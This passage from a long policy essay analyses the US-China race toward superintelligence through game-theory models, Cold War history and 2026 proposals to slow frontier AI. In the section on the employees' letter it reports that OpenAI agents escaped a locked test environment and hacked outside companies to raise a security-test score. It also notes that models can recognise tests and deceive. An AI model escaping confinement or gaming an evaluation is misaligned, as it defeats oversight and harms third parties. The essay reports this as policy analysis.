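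The comparison breaks down because China is a closer rival than Germany was. Germany never got a reactor to work, whereas Chinese companies sell AI models that trail the American ones by months. Captured equipment could settle doubts in 1944 about what Germany was able to do, but it could not settle the present doubts about what China wants.

The second false alarm followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. The next year, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. After satellites photographed the Soviet launch sites, the agencies estimated in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The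 United States was ahead, and the 1958 figure had been 20 to 50 times as high as the new estimate.

Khrushchev's boasts show why official ambitions, including China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, should not be taken at face value. But such ambitions are not always empty. The Soviet Union did have a missile programme, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

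Analysts can use satellites to count missile launchers and data centres, but not to detect a better training method. AI is easier to judge than missiles were in one respect, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and American testers can try them. These tests show what the released models can do, but not what a company is keeping back or what its government intends. In its plan, the White House asks intelligence agencies to find out more about foreign frontier projects and to compare how far rival security services have adopted AI.

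But better information does not necessarily change policy. Kennedy's government knew within a year of taking office that there was no missile gap, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

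## The proposal to race to superintelligence, and the case that racing defeats itself

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), MeriTalk reports. The USCC described AGI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

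The United States still has no such project. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the USCC had cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI in order to dominate the United States. That is a fair criticism, but the best argument for racing holds even if China is not racing yet, as long as it could start.

### The case for going first

The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm every other. A government that held back would have to trust its rivals to hold back too, and one secret project would be enough to ruin it. On this view, the safest course is for democracies to get so far ahead that they can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's argument that a "healthy lead" would let America "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A country that is two years ahead, rather than two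 weeks, can spend a year testing its systems. Washington could then negotiate safety rules for everyone from a position of strength.

Amodei's version, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, was an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His essay was more specific than most about how a winner would use its lead, though he has since proposed plans for a slowdown.

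Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, finds four claims in the argument for racing. The first is that an AI that could give one superpower control of the world's future is possible. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have it. The third is that the United States can build it soon enough. The fourth is that racing remains America's best choice even after other countries respond. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted.

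It is unclear how much stronger a country would have to be to impose its will on others. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy West Point, cites a prediction that the only country with superintelligence could overpower its rivals as easily as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs. Mateusz replies that America was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get what it wanted. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have violently resisted every attempt at contact despite having stone-age tools, but they are weak evidence because no great power has had much reason to conquer them. Still, running a society is harder than destroying it, and advocates of racing want the world to live by American values.

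### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two assumptions that a race depends on: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then ask how a rational China would respond to an American superintelligence project.

It might attack. If an American success would end China's independence, China has a strong reason to hit the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It could use cyber attacks or a limited strike and gamble that America would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this danger:

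- China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no need to.
- America might hide its progress, but a project on that scale needs enormous amounts of electricity, equipment and staff.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Spying makes racing even more likely to defeat itself. If China can steal the research, America loses its lead. If security is good enough to stop the theft, China's only remaining option is force, and a project confined to a few guarded sites is easier to bomb.

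If the AI would provide a decisive advantage, losing control of it is also more likely. Rivals would have time to copy the AI or interfere if progress were slow, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. That would leave less time to check whether the methods for controlling a weaker system still work. Losing control would also be more dangerous, because the AI is assumed to be able to defeat any army.

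Even an AI that obeyed its owners could do great harm in the United States. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. A project meant to protect democracy could therefore make a coup much easier.

This argument does not apply to people who expect AI to strengthen countries gradually, but they have no reason to want a crash programme either. Its weakest claim is that China would know when to strike. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is running, and OpenAI trained its Navier–Stokes model in less than four weeks. If outsiders cannot follow such work, both a deliberate attack and a reliable ban are less likely. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about a ban because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. They acknowledge that this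 could change if developers learn to train such systems on smaller or scattered computers.

### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI is unsure whether he is right. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast with two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, says AI might also counter nuclear weapons by disabling the networks that carry launch orders or by greatly improving missile defence.

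In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains why he doubts all of this. Nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its bombs protect it from invasion. Fearon compares war before 1945 to wrestling, where size and strength decide the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An AI that doubled a country's output or perfected its drones would make it stronger in a conventional war but leave it just as vulnerable to nuclear attack.

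To escape from the auction, a country would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them in flight. Suppose the enemy has 300 and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, it rises to 74 per cent, which still leaves a one in four chance that at least one survives to destroy a city. The enemy can also respond by adding decoys, moving submarines into lakes or smuggling bombs into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

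Fearon objects that no policy makes sense if people can credit AI with any power they can imagine, including mind control. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a good reason not to rule the threat out, but a government needs more than a possibility to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars or risking a war. Fearon's list of countermeasures is more detailed than anyone's account of how AI would defeat them.

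If Fearon is right, coming second is much less terrible than Aschenbrenner fears, at least for a country with nuclear weapons. This weakens the case for racing and makes it less rational for China to attack an American project. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

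Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Their list overlaps with Katzke and Futerman's, but it starts from the point that at most one country can win, and that might not be the United States. China might respond to an American crash programme with one of its own. The United States would then have traded a comfortable lead over a country that was not trying to build superintelligence for a race it might lose.

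Rendall and colleagues worry as much about war through miscalculation as about a planned attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computers that look harmless. But AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could wrongly believe it would win a war. A country that feared a surprise attack might also automate its nuclear forces, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Taiwan is another danger because China claims it and it makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

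People might lose control of a superintelligent AI because training rewards a model's behavior without revealing the reasons behind it. A model that behaves well in tests could be pursuing an aim its developers did not intend, and some frontier models can already recognize tests. A race takes time and researchers away from this problem, discourages rivals from sharing what they learn, and pressures developers to move as fast as the least cautious among them. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the projects dismissed safety concerns.

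The best reply to Aschenbrenner is that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. The June 2026 export order is some evidence against them, since the administration was willing to hold up an American model that it considered dangerous. But it was worried about people misusing the model, which is easier to demonstrate than a hidden flaw in a model's goals.

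Critics of the race to superintelligence propose the modest alternative of sharing safety research. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to give its safety research away. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing works even without a treaty, although safety research that also makes AI more useful would be harder to give to a competitor.

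### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman see an attack on a superintelligence project as the great danger of a race, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats the threat of such an attack as a way to prevent the race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country would bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by spying and secretly interfering with training, then by cyber attacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. To limit the damage if deterrence failed, governments would build large data centres away from cities and agree on the steps of escalation.

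Deterrence is attractive because it does not require rivals to trust each other, but it works only if they are willing to carry out their threats. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* begins with the premise that China expects an American superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. If Chinese leaders instead see AI mainly as a tool for industry, they are unlikely to risk a war over it.

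Timing is a harder problem. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, at a point in its research that nobody can identify with confidence. Waiting too long achieves nothing, while striking too early means starting a war over what may be an ordinary commercial data centre.

Sabotage may also fail to do lasting damage. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyber attacks would be enough. Destroying a data centre would not eliminate the researchers, their methods or any copies of the model stored elsewhere, so the saboteur might have to strike repeatedly. Each country would have good reason to hide or fortify its computers, which would make its rivals more nervous and the deterrent less reliable.

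Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would keep the threat of force but attach it to agreed safety and security standards. A country that broke them would first lose access to chips or face tariffs, and military action would come only in extreme cases. Everyone would then know what triggers a response. But rivals would have to agree on the standards beforehand, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had hoped to avoid needing such an agreement.

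### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how competition erodes safety. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the AI. With probability *s* the AI works, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

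Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

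up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity grows and as more teams join.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner takes so few precautions that the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If it took more precautions, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer. With a lead of 1, it can take every precaution and still win. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead is safer than a small one.

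The table gives the risk of disaster for four races, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Race | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that might be well ahead for all it knows has a lot to lose by cutting corners. Once it learns that it is weak, it gambles. And if two teams learn that they are neck and neck, they both gamble, even if they are both very good. (When enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own, but knowing nothing is never worse than either.)

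The model partly supports a national project. Merging several American companies would reduce the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to do that. But the USCC wanted a project dedicated to racing, and announcing one would probably increase enmity between America and China.

In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A team's chance of beating one rival is

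1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and over 99 per cent if it is 50. In their main example, it is more dangerous for countries to know each other's ability than only their own if *m* is above about 6. Below that, the calming effect of discovering a wide gap outweighs the alarming effect of discovering a narrow one.

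The paper illustrates this with two historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly when the Americans were close behind, and a space race followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. A few hand-picked cases can't test a model, and nobody knows the value of *m* for AI. It would be high if the first country to automate AI research pulled away immediately, and low if countries kept overtaking one another.

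### When racing pays

A worked example shows how much extra danger a country should accept to improve its chances. Let winning be worth 1, losing *v* and catastrophe 0. If neither country races, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If one country races alone, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe rises to *r*. Racing then pays if

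(1 − *r*) × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) > 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*)

| Value of losing (*v*) | Racing alone pays if the risk stays below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 7% |

The more bearable defeat is, the less risk is worth taking to avoid it. Setting *v* at 0 means treating a rival's victory as no better than a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence can do implies a low *v*. Fearon's implies a much higher one, because a country that loses the race still has its nuclear weapons. Two governments that agree completely about the danger of AI could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

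If the rival races too, each country's chance of winning returns to 50 per cent, but the higher risk remains. Both are then worse off than if neither had raced, whatever the value of *v*, as long as *r* is above 5 per cent.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Either side might still race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, so each wants to stay only if the other does. Katzke and Futerman call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

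The worked example can produce either game. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent whenever at least one country races. The table shows the outcome for one of the countries.

| What the two countries do | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Only this country races | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Only the rival races | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Both race | 0.43 | 0.81 |

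When losing is worth 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives the country 0.60 instead of 0.48 if its rival holds back, and 0.43 instead of 0.26 if its rival races, so it races in either case. When losing is worth 0.9, the game is a stag hunt. The country does best by holding back if its rival does, and would race only to avoid being left behind.

Holding back still takes some trust. With losing worth 0.9, the country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 18 per cent chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman's own illustration needs even less. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and being the only one to hold back at 0, so a country that is *p* confident of its rival's restraint should hold back if

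10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

or if *p* is above 11 per cent. This is why they think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

Other stag hunts require much more confidence in the rival. In the earlier case where losing is worth 0, raising the risk from racing to 40 per cent makes mutual restraint better than racing alone, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But being left behind is still so bad that a country would need to be 69 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Fear of AI can therefore make an agreement possible but still hard to reach.

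*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. If two equal countries both regard the race as winner-take-all and small leads count for a lot, they race as long as each thinks a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

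The results change when one country is far ahead. Suppose the leader would win 95 times out of 100 if both made the same choice. The leader can then pause regardless of what its rival does. The follower, whose only real chance is to cut corners, goes on racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be about 3.9 times as bad as a victory would be good. An American lead could therefore make America more careful and China more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of similar races, gives a less gloomy result for weak followers. In its model, they leave a risky technology alone unless they catch up with the leader.

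Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in Britain in 2023. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues accept that the prospects for a pause look limited for now.

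All these models also leave out what countries and companies gain before the race ends. Real developers sell each new system and armies use it, so countries and companies would immediately lose money and power by pausing. On the other hand, each country in the models chooses only once. Real governments can slow down a little, watch their rival and speed up again if it cheats, so they can begin with much less trust than a single all-or-nothing choice would require.

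## The 2026 proposals to slow down, and the talks between Washington and Beijing

In the models of racing, a country that would rather hold back may race anyway because it does not trust its rival to do the same. The leading American AI companies are in a similar position with one another. In the second half of 2026, first their employees and then their chief executives said publicly that AI development might have to slow down.

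### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cyber security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training. Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

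A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

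The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it expects the need to arise "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz). The request makes most sense if China could eventually take part, although an effort among allies alone would also be international.

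### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown to begin and gave two reasons. First, he says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. In August METR had found no clear acceleration in algorithms, but it relied on public records, while Amodei can see what happens inside Anthropic. His second reason is the OpenAI incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

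Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers can study these behaviours. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

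Until China agrees, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their companies' lead. He fears that if China led, its developers would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

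*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants safety talks with China but would keep the export controls on chips.

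Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect these promises to cost much.

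In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

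### OpenAI's limit on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, rather than how fast it improves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for keeping superintelligence within limits relative to human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

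A limit needs a measure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight possibilities. Better models have lower perplexity. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that relying on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model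 by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text.

If every company slows down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead, but if the leader stops at a fixed level of capability, a follower seven months behind catches up in seven months. OpenAI's proposal would limit capability, so it depends more on Chinese companies accepting the same limit than a proportional slowdown would, unless the leading companies can show that their safeguards are good enough before Chinese ones catch up. Altman and Brockman call for a commitment from "every frontier lab", but labs below the limit would still have a strong incentive to race towards it.

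### Spending a lead

Amodei's rule about China is a version of Aschenbrenner's idea that a country can use its lead in AI to make time for safety work. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead has averaged about seven months. If China kept to its old pace, America could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. Either way, America would gain seven months for safety work.

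That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. A leader can delay itself by its lead plus any delay to its rival and still stay ahead. For America to delay itself by a year, China would have to be delayed by at least five months, and for two years, by at least 17 months.

Some of that delay might come without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. The effect would be smaller if those companies depended less on American models. *AI 2040*, an earlier plan from the same group, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start domestically.

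To slow down without falling behind, a country also needs to know how large its lead is. Estimates of the American lead differ by several months and vary between skills. A country that paused for seven months because its average lead was seven months could fall behind in cyber operations, where its lead may be shorter and being behind does the most harm.

The American companies would also have to slow down together, because each has American competitors closer behind it than China is. AI Impacts asks why Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all say that AI poses a huge risk, could not simply meet and agree to do so. But competition law restricts what rivals may agree about production, and an agreement among four chief executives would not bind China or any company founded later.

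The time gained by slowing down also helps little unless researchers use it well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks.

The same reasoning can justify widening the lead before using any of it. If a seven-month lead allows seven months of safety work, a two-year lead would allow two years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that his measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In a paper about 2028, Anthropic urges policymakers to secure a "commanding lead" through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations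 for AI policy* also includes extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks.

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, but only slowing the rival gives researchers more time. If America sprinted, it might gain an extra year's lead but reach dangerous systems a year earlier. It could then pause for an extra year, but that would only make up for the year it lost by sprinting. Researchers would have more advanced models to study during the pause, but no more time overall. Delaying China would give them more time, so Amodei's support for export controls is consistent with his case for slowing down, whereas support for a crash programme would not be.

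Holding China back gives it less reason to cooperate. Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a "closing window", raising the danger of a preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. There is also no obvious point at which a government would decide that its lead was large enough to slow down.

### Opposition in Washington and doubts elsewhere

The day after Amodei's first essay, President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and wanted to stay ahead, and that whoever won the AI race "wins". He blamed talk of disaster on "very negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and called losing the American edge a national security threat. Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published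 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took both remarks from American reports. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Trump and Johnson also spoke of guardrails. Amodei writes that a later White House accord on "super intelligence" recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration therefore disagrees with him more about speed than about whether anyone should check the models.

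David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry getting the government to write rules that benefit its established companies (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge has some basis, since Anthropic can afford audits more easily than a new company can and would gain from measures that hold back Chinese competitors. But Amodei also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for the harm they do even when they follow the rules, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Companies seeking convenient rules usually want the opposite, as many did when they lobbied for the 2025 moratorium on state laws.

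Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not trust the industry to restrain itself. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by asking for evaluators to be written into law.

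Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not say which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Winning a war with drones takes minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines as well as a good model. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it would obey the Chinese government.

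The first objection is correct about what the argument lacks. But drones are a better example for Amodei than Bauschard allows, because China is strong in manufacturing, and cyber operations would be an even better one. The alleged contradiction is a weaker objection, because Amodei presents loss of control and Chinese domination as alternative dangers, and a government could reasonably worry about both.

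### The Chinese response

Most of the published Chinese reaction comes from Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group. It quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would obstruct sound global rules for AI. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told the paper that AI rules should not be used to lock in one country's technological advantage. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called Amodei's argument contradictory because he seeks China's cooperation while trying to restrict its development.

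State media choose whom to quote, so these remarks show what the government is happy to publish, not what Chinese developers think. Guo and Xin both called for cooperation, but neither offered to slow Chinese AI in return. Their objection still has merit regardless of who makes it, because an equal slowdown would leave China permanently behind, and Amodei's plan would combine it with controls meant to push China back further.

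*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, makes a similar point. It argues that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate, and cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat.

### What the two governments agreed

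Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. They met again in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | Meeting | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Washington | Both governments' written texts |
| Communication channel for AI incidents | Washington | Both governments' written texts |
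| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term | Washington | American claim; the Chinese text has "AI" |
| Guardrails for AI | Shenzhen | Announcement without details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Shenzhen | American official's remarks on television |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two September texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for artificial intelligence in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about machines far more intelligent than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term.

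Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. The White House announced more specific terms for coal, with China to import at least 10 million tonnes from America, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be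 "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account includes only the broader principle that AI should stay under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work, and Bessent's remarks do not define a "major" action. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included that agreement in their published accounts.

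### What rivals could check

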